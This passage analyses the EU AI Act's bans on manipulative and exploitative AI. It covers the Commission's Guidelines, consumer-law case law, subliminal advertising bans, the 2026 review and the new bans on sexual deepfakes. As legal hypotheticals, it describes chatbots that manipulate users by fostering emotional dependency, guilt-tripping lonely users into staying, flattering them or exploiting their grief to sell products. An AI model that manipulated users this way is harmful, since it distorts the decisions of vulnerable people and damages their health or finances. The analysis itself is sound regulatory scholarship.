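The Commission acknowledges that psychological harm is hard to measure and may not be apparent at first. Its main example is a companion chatbot that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Suicidal behaviour is plainly serious, but the Commission doesn't say whether dependence alone would count as significant harm.

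It also doesn't name a sum of money. One of its examples is insurance pricing that exploits poorer customers' situation and charges them more for the same cover. A premium that means little to a wealthy customer can be a serious burden for a poorer one, so the threshold presumably depends on what the victim can afford. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the list of bans, leaves the threshold open for AI-assisted scams. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret "significant financial harm" in practice.

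It is also unclear whether small harms to many people add up to a significant harm. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a million users into spending five euros each. Scale counts in favour of significance, but the Commission also requires the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". On that wording, a loss of five euros stays insignificant however many people suffer it, and scale can only worsen a harm that is already significant for each person. Accumulation over time is different, because one person who loses five euros every day for a year has lost a lot.

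*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) counts at least seven EU laws that deal with manipulative design, and describes the AI Act as the one that explicitly limits its ban to significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the ban's overall threshold high and partly "highly subjective". It compares significant harm with "significant effect", the broader term EU data protection law uses for automated decisions. For example, political targeting based on profiles could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them.

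Li and colleagues' worry about accurate but misleading answers matters most for diffuse harm, where a chatbot slightly distorts the views of a great many people but nobody can show a serious loss.

### Causation and foreseeability

Krook expects significant harm to be difficult to prove for chatbots. A Belgian man died after six weeks of conversations with the chatbot Eliza. The harm could not be more serious, but it is hard to connect it with what the chatbot wrote. Krook argues that harm may accumulate over such a period and that the ban should then apply outright. Counting accumulated harm helps to show that the harm was significant, but linking it to the chatbot still requires evidence.

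The Commission sets a fairly low standard for this link. The link must be "plausible" or "reasonably likely", judged objectively by technical and scientific criteria. The authority does not need to be certain, and the harm need not have happened yet.

The Commission also considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures against it. These questions concern fault more than causation. A failed filter does not change what caused the runner's heart attack, though good filters make another one less likely. As with "merely incidental" manipulation, the Commission has added a duty of care to a condition whose text doesn't include one.

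It adds that the opacity of a system "may affect the conclusion" on causation, but does not say in which direction. The better reading is that opacity counts against the provider, because providers would have a reason to keep their systems opaque if it counted in their favour.

Harm from external factors that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee does not count. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life that the provider doesn't know about and that happen outside his interactions with the system. This exclusion is narrower for chatbots than it first appears. If the user tells the chatbot about his divorce, the divorce becomes part of the interaction, and a chatbot that then exploits his grief is using what he told it. A provider with millions of users also knows that some of them are depressed, even if it can't tell which.

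### Changing one fact at a time

The well-being chatbot satisfies every condition as the Commission describes it. Changing single facts shows how far the ban extends.

| Changed fact | Condition affected | Does Article 5(1)(a) still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has fallen ill yet | None | Yes, if serious illness is reasonably likely |
| The chatbot gives everybody the same wrong advice about water by mistake | Technique | Unclear |
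| It explains the risks and applies no pressure, and the runner overtrains anyway | Impaired decision | No |
| Users would have trained just as hard without the chatbot | Changed decision | No |
| The advice leads only to sore legs for two days | Significant harm | Probably not, unless it keeps happening |
| The runner follows moderate advice and collapses from a heart defect nobody knew about | Causal link | Probably not |
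| The provider tested for this kind of pressure and blocked nearly all of it | Technique and causal link | Probably not |

The second row depends on the exception for hallucination, which the Commission reserves mainly for systems not meant for sensitive contexts such as health. A provider that advertises exercise advice will have trouble arguing that its product is not meant for health contexts.

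In the fourth row, the ban can still apply even if the chatbot doesn't change what one runner does. The authority examines the product, including whether it is likely to change what other users do.

The last row follows from the Commission's conclusion that a provider infringes the ban if its chatbot is capable of distorting behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures. This implies that a provider that has taken such measures may comply even if its chatbot occasionally causes harm. The Commission does not say how often this can happen before the provider infringes the ban.

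### Exploiting vulnerable people

If the runner is fourteen years old, Article 5(1)(b) may apply instead. The Commission interprets "vulnerabilities" broadly, as any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that affects people's decisions or behaviour, but the susceptibility must result from belonging to a group defined by age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Age includes both childhood (up to eighteen) and old age. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that hinders participation in society. The third ground covers, for example, people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. It can also cover temporary situations, such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status.

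Loneliness is not on the list of protected vulnerabilities because, according to the Commission, anybody may experience loneliness or a grievance, so neither is specific to a social or economic situation. If a companion chatbot exploits the loneliness of a forty-year-old man, it can breach only Article 5(1)(a), so the authority must prove a listed technique and an impaired decision. If he has a long-term depressive illness that the chatbot exploits, he may be protected on the ground of disability. If a user is eighty, his isolation may be connected with his age, and the Commission mentions the isolation of many older people as something that manipulators exploit. The same messages may therefore need different proof depending on the user's age and medical history, which the provider often doesn't know.

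"Exploiting" a vulnerability means objectively making use of it in a harmful way. Advertising predatory loans to people in poor postcodes qualifies if it is likely to cause them significant financial harm. Targeting people by the model of their phone does not, because phone model is too weak an indicator of whether someone belongs to a vulnerable group. An app does not exploit disabled people merely because they cannot use it, and a system that disadvantages poor people because its training data is biased does not automatically exploit them either. That changes if the provider or deployer knows about unlawful discrimination and the likely serious harm, and does nothing about it.

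According to the Commission, Article 5(1)(b) has no clause on informed decisions because the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce their capacity to make such decisions. An authority therefore does not have to show that a fourteen-year-old would have decided sensibly without the chatbot. This reasoning fits children better than unemployed adults, who may fully understand a loan agreement and sign it because they need the money.

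The Commission calls this "the only noteworthy difference" between the concepts of distortion in the two bans. But Article 5(1)(b) also lacks the clause about a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. The Commission supplies this requirement by applying its explanation of distortion to both bans. A court that followed the wording more closely could find that behaviour was distorted even if no decision changed, which would make the ban easier to apply to children's compulsive use of a chatbot.

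When both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect. Article 5(1)(b) applies if the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit its weaknesses, while Article 5(1)(a) applies if the manipulation would work regardless of those weaknesses.

### Lawful persuasion and other exclusions

The Commission treats influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy as "lawful persuasion", which falls outside the ban. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must also give relevant and accurate information, explain the system's objectives and how it works, and leave people able to evaluate what they are told.

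Interests also matter, because manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both. The Commission contrasts two systems that recognise customers' emotions. One does so with their knowledge to give them better support, and the other does so secretly to offer them a higher price when they are most likely to buy.

Few chatbots explain their objectives in the way this description of lawful persuasion requires. That alone doesn't break the law, because the ban covers only systems that meet all of its conditions. A large amount of influence falls between lawful persuasion and the ban because it is less than transparent but not seriously harmful. A provider can therefore use lawful persuasion as a design goal, but Article 5 also permits systems that fall short of it.

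Consent can also matter. The Commission accepts an app that teaches a language through subliminal techniques if it operates transparently and users freely agree to them. Compliance with data protection and consumer law makes a breach of the ban less likely but doesn't rule one out. Recital 29 makes exceptions for medical treatment and ordinary advertising. The Commission also lets a bank consider a customer's age for a loan if the bank complies with the relevant laws and the service is designed to protect and benefit vulnerable customers.

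Other systems fall outside the bans because serious harm is unlikely. A company may send its staff fake phishing messages as training, and a music service may infer listeners' moods to recommend songs if it avoids giving them too many depressing ones. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting causes temporary stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers that the health benefits outweigh them.

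The smoking example is hard to reconcile with the Commission's concern for autonomy. The Commission says that the chatbot makes "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits", although subliminal techniques are hidden by definition. The well-being chatbot and the smoking chatbot could influence users in much the same way, and the main difference is that the first damages their health and the second improves it. Under this law, a provider may therefore manipulate people for their own good if it is right about what is good for them.

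The Commission's examples include both permitted and prohibited companion chatbots. A chatbot may use human-like features to make itself more appealing and its users "more engaged", provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". The chatbot in the Commission's example of psychological harm uses similar features and makes users emotionally dependent. A provider would need some measure, such as hours of use or withdrawal from friends, to tell whether its chatbot causes engagement or dependency, but the Commission doesn't offer one.

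### A narrow ban or a precautionary one?

The Guidelines give conflicting instructions for such borderline cases. The Commission wants the scope of the bans "interpreted narrowly" (paragraph 57), but it also recommends a comprehensive approach to significant harm that includes indirect and systemic effects (paragraph 93). It calls for a precautionary approach for children and other vulnerable groups where there is uncertainty and a potential for significant harm (paragraph 115).

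The Commission gives two reasons for reading the bans narrowly. The first, interference with other people's freedoms, is if anything a reason to read them broadly. The second, the high fines, is much stronger, because people should not face severe penalties under a stretched reading of the law.

The comprehensive approach rests partly on Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns environmental policy and contains the precautionary principle. In the nature conservation cases that the Commission cites, precaution means that an authority withholds permission for a project until the scientific doubts are resolved. Article 5 has no permission stage. If authorities applied precaution in the same way under Article 5, they could fine a company for a harm that nobody was sure its product would cause.

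One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to read the legal terms narrowly but apply precaution to the evidence. An authority would then keep a high threshold for significant harm, but act on incomplete evidence that a chatbot is likely to cause it. This works fairly well for paragraph 115, which concerns uncertainty, but less well for paragraph 93, which concerns what counts as significant. The Commission even counts wider social costs, such as healthcare spending, when it assesses harm to vulnerable groups. It also extends Article 5(1)(b) to harm to groups, which the text of that ban does not mention.

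The other possibility is a narrow reading for most adults and a precautionary one for protected groups. Paragraph 115 supports this approach, which also fits the purpose of Article 5(1)(b). But it would leave the lonely forty-year-old with the weaker protection, however dependent he had become.

The Commission has since chosen the narrow reading in one important case. Paragraph 116 of the Guidelines lists systems that generate child sexual abuse material and strategies for grooming children among its examples of serious harm under Article 5(1)(b). But in its 2026 report, the Commission concludes that neither manipulation ban covers systems that produce such material or non-consensual sexual images, because they "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour". The two positions are consistent if paragraph 116 concerns only the degree of harm, but a developer who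 read only the Guidelines could easily have concluded that Article 5(1)(b) covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that separate bans on both kinds of system took effect on 2 December 2026, and that they require neither distorted behaviour nor proof of significant harm.

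## What have courts made of the same words in consumer and advertising law?

The European Commission explains "material distortion" in its Guidelines by referring to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), whose definition the AI Act follows almost word for word. Businesses and authorities have argued about that definition before the Court of Justice since the directive took effect in 2007. No court has yet interpreted the AI Act's ban, so the Court's judgments on the directive are the best evidence of how a court might interpret it.

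### How the UCPD works

The UCPD forbids businesses to treat consumers unfairly before, during or after a sale. An authority can show that a practice is unfair in three ways:

1. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or is likely to.
2. Narrower provisions cover misleading practices, which deceive consumers or withhold important information, and aggressive ones, which rely on harassment, coercion or undue influence.
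3. A blacklist in Annex I names practices that are always unfair, such as falsely stating that an offer is about to end. It had 31 entries in 2005, and the EU legislators have since added more.

The blacklist works like a set of rules, and the other provisions are standards. As Emiliou (2024) explains in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, only the listed practices are unfair without a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU legislators can change the list. (An advocate general gives the Court independent advice before it rules.) The AI Act has no such list for manipulation.

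Outside the blacklist, the authority has to consider how an average consumer would react, meaning a hypothetical person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. The test isn't statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of customers were misled by an advertisement. Judges decide for themselves what the typical reaction would be, although the Commission advises them to use behavioural research.

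### A missing laptop and a split price

In March 2008 an Italian supermarket group advertised discounts of up to 50% in a leaflet whose offers included a cheap laptop. A customer went to the shop in Trento during the promotion, found that the laptop was unavailable and complained. The Italian competition authority (AGCM) fined two companies for misleading consumers. The dispute reached the Court of Justice as *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013).

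The Italian court asked whether false or deceptive information is enough for a breach, or whether it must also be likely to change a consumer's decision. The language versions of the directive seemed to differ on this. The Court required both conditions, which narrowed the standard. But it also widened the standard by holding that a "transactional decision" includes any decision directly related to a purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop. A customer who goes to the shop because of a misleading leaflet has therefore made a transactional decision, even if he buys nothing.

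The narrowing part adds little to the AI Act, which already expressly requires a changed decision. The widening part could matter a lot for chatbots. If walking into a shop is a decision, opening an app or staying in a conversation for another hour probably is too. But the Court relied on the UCPD's broad definition, which even covers a consumer's decision not to act. The AI Act doesn't define "decision", so the analogy supports a broad reading without requiring it.

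The Commission cites this judgment for a different point, that accurate information can mislead, but the Court did not decide that. That rule comes from Article 6(1) of the UCPD, which covers deceptive presentation "even if the information is factually correct", and the AI Act's ban contains no such words.

The judgment in *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) is better support. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *ECJ clarifies UCPD issues in Canal Digital case*, a Danish television company advertised subscriptions for DKK 99 a month. A further charge of DKK 389 every six months appeared less prominently, or not at all. Together the charges came to about DKK 164 a month, roughly two thirds more than the advertised price. The full price was on the company's website, but Danish prosecutors still brought criminal proceedings.

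*Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* (2016), a digest from the case-law service IPPT, quotes the Court's answers. Splitting a price and highlighting one part is misleading if it is likely to make the offer look cheaper than it is and so change the consumer's decision. The company could not excuse a misleading advertisement by saying the television slot was short, although a court does take limited time and space into account when deciding whether the company left something out. A trader that supplies all the information the directive lists can still mislead people through the way it presents that information.

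This widened the standard, and most of it should carry over to AI. The highlighted price was correct, but the emphasis on it was deceptive. A chatbot does something similar if it gives a user five true reasons to buy a risky investment and mentions the risk in a subordinate clause. The ruling also suggests that making all the required disclosures doesn't protect a provider if the conversation as a whole gives a false impression. The Commission cites the case for a more modest proposition, that a practice need only be likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

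### Cognitive biases

*Compass Banca* (2024) is the most important of these cases for manipulative AI, because it concerns people's predictable errors of judgement. Between 2015 and 2018, the Italian lender Compass Banca offered borrowers insurance against events unrelated to the loan and had them sign both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but the AGCM argued that many customers took the two contracts for a single offer. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank refused but offered to contact customers after a week, ask whether they still wanted the policy, and cover that week's premium. The AGCM found an aggressive practice and fined the bank EUR 4.7 million.

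On appeal, the Italian Council of State asked whether the "average consumer" should reflect research on bounded rationality, which shows that people often decide without all the relevant information and choose differently depending on how the options are presented. The Court answered that the definition does not rule out cognitive biases. But a risk of bias is not enough for a breach. An authority must have "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice could affect a reasonably observant person's consent so much that it materially distorts behaviour.

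Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a cautious update with a rather high threshold, and expect courts in different member states to apply it differently. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a European consumer law blog, argues that the Court left judges to decide how much protection consumers should have, a normative question that behavioural research can't answer.

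The judgment widened what an authority may take into account but kept the evidence requirements high. Both parts probably apply to manipulative AI too. The Guidelines cite the case and describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases. To win a case about a chatbot that flatters users, an authority would need evidence about that chatbot in that setting, such as the provider's own experiments comparing users who received flattering replies with users who did not. Showing that the chatbot uses flattery and citing a psychology paper on flattery would not be enough.

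Advocate General Emiliou had gone further, suggesting that a court may regard the average consumer as unable to make an informed decision about a product that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress. The Court did not adopt this passage, and an advocate general's opinion isn't binding. But the passage would be useful to an authority in a case about a companion chatbot whose typical user is in distress.

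The Council of State also asked whether "framing" of this kind, which makes a choice look obligatory, is always aggressive. The Court said it is not, because framing is not on the blacklist and "does not, as such, imply the existence of acts of pressure". But it can be misleading if it gives people the impression that they cannot have the loan without the insurance. In a judgment of 8 July 2025, listed in the Italian administrative courts' newsletter (Giustizia amministrativa, 2025), the Council of State held that framing is not in itself an aggressive practice.

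This narrowed what counts as an aggressive practice, but that narrowing should matter less under the AI Act. The AGCM had to show pressure because it had called the practice aggressive, whereas an authority applying Article 5(1)(a) does not have to choose between manipulation and deception.

### When influence becomes pressure

*Orange Polska* (2019) is the Court's main statement on undue influence, though the Guidelines do not rely on it in their account of distortion. The Polish telecoms company Orange sent couriers with contracts to the homes of customers, who had to sign or refuse them while the courier waited. Customers had been able to read the standard terms online beforehand. The Polish courts asked whether this procedure was aggressive.

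The Court held that the practice was not aggressive by itself. *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), another post on the same blog, explains that undue influence need not be otherwise unlawful, but it must actively involve pressure amounting to "forced conditioning of the consumer's will". A waiting courier does not meet this test. Agence Europe's news report, *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice*, describes the customers' earlier chance to read the terms as decisive. The blog post points to a passage in the judgment that makes this less certain, because it implies that even a lack of earlier access would not be enough to make the practice aggressive.

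The Court then gave examples of what would be enough. A courier might tell the customer that the terms will get worse if she delays, that she risks contractual penalties, or that his employer will give him a bad assessment if she doesn't sign. The last example, a guilt trip, closely resembles a companion chatbot telling a lonely user it will be sad if he logs off. The blacklist contains a similar practice, telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in jeopardy if they do not buy.

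The judgment narrowed the standard, and the blog post criticises it for not explaining how much pressure a consumer should be able to withstand. The judgment's examples are easier to apply to AI than its definition. A court could reasonably treat a guilt trip by a chatbot as manipulative because the Court of Justice already regards a guilt trip by a courier as potentially aggressive. But it would be a mistake to require pressure for every breach of Article 5(1)(a). The article also covers subliminal techniques, which people cannot feel as pressure, so the legislators cannot have meant pressure to be a general condition.

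An earlier case shows how much easier a blacklist is to apply. Two Italian operators sold SIM cards with paid services already switched on, without telling customers. The Court held in 2018 that this was aggressive, although nobody had pressured the customers in person, according to Agence Europe's *Selling SIM cards containing pre-activated chargeable services*. The blacklist bans demanding payment for things consumers did not ask for, so the Court did not need to consider how much pressure the customers were under.

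### How far the comparison holds

The two laws share a definition of distortion, but they differ in most other respects.

| | UCPD | Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Consumers dealing with a business | Anybody |
| Decisions covered | Buying, paying, keeping a product, and steps directly related to these | Any decision |
| Conduct | Misleading, aggressive or professionally careless | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
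| Harm | No separate condition | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Practices that are always forbidden | Those on the blacklist | None |

The most serious gap in this case law is that it has no harm condition. A wasted trip to a supermarket, about DKK 65 a month in extra charges, an unwanted insurance policy and a hasty phone contract would probably all fall below the AI Act's harm threshold for most people. The cases therefore help to interpret "materially distorting" but are almost no help with "significant harm", the condition most likely to decide a case about a chatbot.

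The UCPD has no harm condition, which may also affect how a court reads the words it shares with the AI Act. Under the UCPD, courts rely mainly on the distortion test to separate unfair selling from ordinary selling. Under the AI Act, the harm condition already excludes minor cases, so a court could set a lower bar for distortion. A provider would answer that the high fines justify a higher bar. The first argument seems better, because the legislators copied the definition knowing what the fines would be.

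The UCPD's wording also supports the argument that the Commission's "substantially reduced ability" sets the threshold for impairment too high. The directive defines distortion as "appreciably" impairing a consumer's ability to decide, but it requires an aggressive practice to "significantly" impair freedom of choice. EU legislators evidently distinguish between the two words, and they chose "appreciably" for the AI Act's distortion test.

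The restriction to commercial decisions causes a different problem, because the Court developed the average-consumer standard as a compromise between protecting people from being misled and letting goods move freely. The Commission excludes very credulous or naive consumers from protection because protecting them would create an unjustified barrier to trade. That reasoning makes some sense in a dispute about laptops, but much less when a chatbot encourages a credulous man to harm himself, since no legitimate trade depends on allowing that. The Guidelines allow for such cases by letting authorities consider specific individuals where the average person is a poor guide.

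In a 2015 case summarised in IPPT's *Unfair commercial practices*, the Court held that wrong information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, so a provider cannot escape the UCPD by arguing that its chatbot said something to only one person. Article 9 of the directive also requires authorities to consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That would closely fit a case where a user tells a shopping chatbot about his divorce and it uses his grief to sell him something.

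Consumer law often has a lower threshold than the AI Act for commercial chatbots. A chatbot that misleads users into paying for a modest subscription can breach the UCPD while falling well short of what Article 5(1)(a) prohibits. A provider that checks its product only against the AI Act may therefore overlook the law it is more likely to break.

### Bans on subliminal advertising

European broadcasting law has banned subliminal advertising since 1989. The ban is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television, on-demand services and, since a 2018 amendment, advertising on video-sharing platforms. Under it, commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". The article does not define these techniques or require that they cause distortion or harm. In *Prohibited AI practices*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Radel-Cormann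 (2025) notes that the Commission presents the AI Act's ban as supporting the directive's aims.

The ban goes back to a scare that began in 1957. James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed to have raised sales at a New Jersey cinema by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted the experiment was a gimmick.

In the United States, viewers complained about a television advertisement for a children's game that flashed the words "Get it". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, responded in January 1974 with a public notice declaring that subliminal broadcasts are contrary to the public interest and intended to deceive, "whether effective or not". This policy statement set out what the FCC expects of licensed stations, but the FCC did not turn it into a detailed rule.

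The FCC has hardly ever applied its policy against subliminal messages. In 1987 it admonished KMEZ, a Dallas radio station, for broadcasting subliminal messages against smoking, and it did not need to show harm. The European Commission's Guidelines, by contrast, would permit much the same thing in a stop-smoking chatbot.

The best-known complaint came in 2000, after a Republican television advertisement attacking Al Gore's health policy showed the word "RATS" for about a thirtieth of a second, as part of the word "bureaucrats". Two Democratic senators asked the FCC to investigate. It questioned the stations that had shown the advertisement and closed the matter in March 2001 without penalising anyone or deciding whether a word that some viewers had noticed was subliminal.

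National regulators enforce Europe's broadcasting ban on "subliminal techniques", and there seems to be no public count of their cases. The Court of Justice appears never to have interpreted the phrase in broadcasting law, although the ban is more than 35 years old.

This record is hard to interpret. Broadcasters may have obeyed the bans, or they may have had no reason to break them because subliminal messages work poorly. Some may also have broken them without anyone noticing, since viewers can't complain about what they don't perceive. The second explanation is probably the most important, but all three would produce the same small number of cases. A lack of decisions under Article 5(1)(a) would be just as ambiguous.

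When the Commission proposed to ban subliminal techniques in AI in 2021, the phrase had been in European law for 32 years, but the Court of Justice had never ruled on its meaning. The Guidelines mention the broadcasting ban in a footnote but take no definition from it. The Commission therefore had to write its own definition of "subliminal", whereas for "material distortion" it could cite one that courts had applied to supermarkets, banks and television companies.

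## What has happened to the EU ban since the guidance appeared?

The wording of the two manipulation bans, Article 5(1)(a) and (b), has not changed since the Guidelines appeared in February 2025, and no authority appears to have applied either ban to a product. But the European Commission has reviewed the list of bans and explained which kinds of product it thinks these two cover. The legislators have added two bans on sexual images, and the main enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

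### How the Commission reviewed the list

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 needs changing. The Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026. Only the European Parliament and the Council can amend Article 5, so a review can lead at most to a legislative proposal. The first review still matters to developers because the Commission had to decide what the existing bans cover before it could say what was missing.

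The Commission considers changing the list only if two conditions are met:

1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 does not already cover it.
2. Other EU laws do not close the gap.

This test makes it easy for the Commission to leave the list unchanged. The first condition fails if the Commission reads the existing bans broadly, and the second fails if it reads consumer or platform law broadly. It can therefore answer a call for a new ban by saying that the worst cases are probably covered already, without identifying any of them. It gave roughly this answer about most of the manipulative practices it considered.

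The evidence came from three sources, the first of which was the member states. Most of those at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that enforcement had not begun, so nobody had experience of how the bans worked.

The second was a public consultation in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans, and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list of bans. This is weak evidence that the public is content with the bans, because the consultation was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems and its respondents included 150 companies but only five consumer organisations.

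The third was a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The database uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from news reports, and contained 3,791 for the period from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30% of the total more closely, and about two thirds of those, roughly 750, were relevant to Article 5.

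The Commission does not say how many of the 750 incidents involved manipulation. Its examples of incidents that Article 5 already covers are real-time biometric identification and emotion recognition in the workplace. It had too little information to decide whether Article 5 covers some of the others. News reports are a poor source on manipulation in particular, because a journalist can see that a shop has installed facial recognition cameras but can rarely tell whether a chatbot impaired somebody's ability to make a decision. The incidents were also at least a year old when the review came out.

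### What the Commission says about chatbots, dark patterns and scams

| Practice | Do the manipulation bans cover it, according to the Commission? | Other EU rules it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help or therapy chatbots | The most harmful ones potentially | Medical devices, transparency |
| Companion chatbots | Possibly, if they manipulate people or harmfully exploit vulnerabilities | DSA, data protection, transparency |
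| Dark patterns and addictive design | Yes, in the most harmful instances | UCPD, DSA |
| Scams and financial fraud | Possibly, if the financial harm is significant and the AI system plausibly caused it | None |
| Political disinformation | Possibly in part, if all the conditions are met | DSA, political advertising, transparency |
| Non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | No | None |

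The DSA is the Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through interface design.

The only clear "yes" in the table is for dark patterns and addictive design, and even there the Commission gives no example of a "most harmful" instance. On companion chatbots, the Commission says little more than that they may breach the ban if they meet its conditions. Developers learn that these products have no general exemption, but not which behaviours would make one illegal.

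The Commission was a little more specific about what it would not add to the list. Voice clones in consumer apps and AI-generated personas for political messaging were among the suggestions that did not seem to reach the threshold for a ban. This fits the Guidelines, where a synthetic voice becomes a problem when somebody uses it to impersonate a relative in a seriously harmful scam.

The Act has a gap in its coverage of self-help chatbots. One member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, which would subject them to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The Commission answered that a chatbot marketed for a specific mental health condition is likely to be a medical device, and so faces strict controls under a separate law. Most other self-help chatbots do not fit any of the Act's high-risk categories unless they also try to recognise users' emotions.

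A provider that markets its chatbot for "wellbeing" rather than for treating depression may have only one significant duty under the AI Act, to tell users they are talking to a machine. The next stricter rule is the ban, which carries fines of up to 7% of turnover. If such a chatbot causes moderate harm, an authority must either stretch the ban to cover it or use another law. The Commission has promised to monitor these products and collect more evidence before it considers any change.

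### Why sexual images needed separate bans

The Commission concluded that the ban does not cover AI-generated sexual images, because generating such an image does not manipulate the person it shows. Its review does not mention paragraph 116 of the Guidelines, which had suggested that Article 5(1)(b) might cover the generation of child sexual abuse material.

The newer reading fits the text of the Act better, because the ban requires distorted behaviour as well as harm. Suppose a teenager asks an app for a fake nude picture of a classmate and gets one. The classmate may suffer badly, but the app has not influenced any decision of hers, and she may not know that the picture exists. In a voice-cloning scam, by contrast, the victim hears the voice and decides to send money.

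The Commission's reasoning leaves out people who see a fake picture and believe it. If an employer dismissed a woman because of a convincing fake, the employer's distorted decision would have seriously harmed her, and Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to "another person". But an authority would struggle to show that the AI system, rather than the person who sent the picture, had deceived the employer.

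By the time the Commission published its review, the legislators were already changing the law. According to PPC Land, a news site on digital advertising, the Parliament and the Council had reached a provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI on 7 May 2026. They adopted it on 8 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It added two points to Article 5(1), which have applied since 2 December 2026:

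- **Point (ba)** bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.
- **Point (bb)** bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an EU directive from 2011 defines it.

The legislators explained these terms in much more detail than any term in the manipulation bans. The preamble names the body parts that count as intimate and excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body. Editing an existing intimate picture, for example by brightening it, is outside the ban if the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. The preamble also protects testers who try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check whether it complies, provided that national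 law permits this.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Points (ba) and (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Must somebody's behaviour be distorted? | Yes | No |
| Must there be significant harm? | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No |
| When does a provider answer for unintended results? | When the technique has the prohibited effect | When the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and safeguards are inadequate |
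| Where do safeguards appear? | Mainly in the non-binding Guidelines | In the Act itself |
| When does a deployer break the law? | Also when the distortion is only an effect | Only when it uses the system for the purpose of making such material |

### Amending the law or stretching it

The Commission could instead have tried to interpret Article 5(1)(b) more broadly, arguing that an image generator "exploits" a child's vulnerability simply by producing abusive pictures of children. That reading would have applied at once, without a vote. But it would also have removed the need to show distorted behaviour for the many other products the article covers, so lenders and game developers would have faced a wider ban because of a problem with image generators.

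The amendment avoids this side effect. It also gave companies more than four months' notice and specifies what counts as a defence. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or make it sufficiently unlikely, given how users can be expected to get around them. Which safeguards are reasonable also depends on how the provider releases the system, for example as open source.

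The drawback was that the new bans began to apply 22 months after the original ones. In the meantime, the Commission had to rely on other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions an investigation that the Commission opened in January 2026 under the EU's other digital rules. That investigation, into the chatbot Grok, was under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

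The amendment may also affect how courts read the older bans. Legislators considered it "necessary to amend Article 5" to deal with these images, so a court is unlikely to find that the manipulation bans already covered them.

A second inference is worse for chatbot providers. The rule that excuses a provider with adequate safeguards applies expressly to points (ba) and (bb) only, so an injured user could argue that the legislators knew how to write such a defence and chose not to give it to providers of manipulative systems. The provider would reply that the legislators were not revising the manipulation bans in 2026, and that Recital 29 already takes account of factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. The user has the better argument on the text alone, but the provider is safer before the AI Office, which has reason to follow the Commission's own Guidelines.

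The legislators probably could not define manipulation in general as precisely as they defined these images, because whether a message is manipulative depends on who receives it and what it does to them. A narrower rule would be easier to write. For example, it could ban companion chatbots that reproducibly use guilt to stop children from ending a conversation, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. A developer could test for that behavior before release, but the rule would not cover any form of manipulation that its drafters had not thought of.

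### Who enforces the manipulation bans

The Commission's review gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which differs from the date in the Guidelines. On 3 August, the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) that enforcement had begun. The AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement.

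For a chatbot, the division depends mostly on who made the underlying model.

| System | Who supervises its provider? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| A companion app that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
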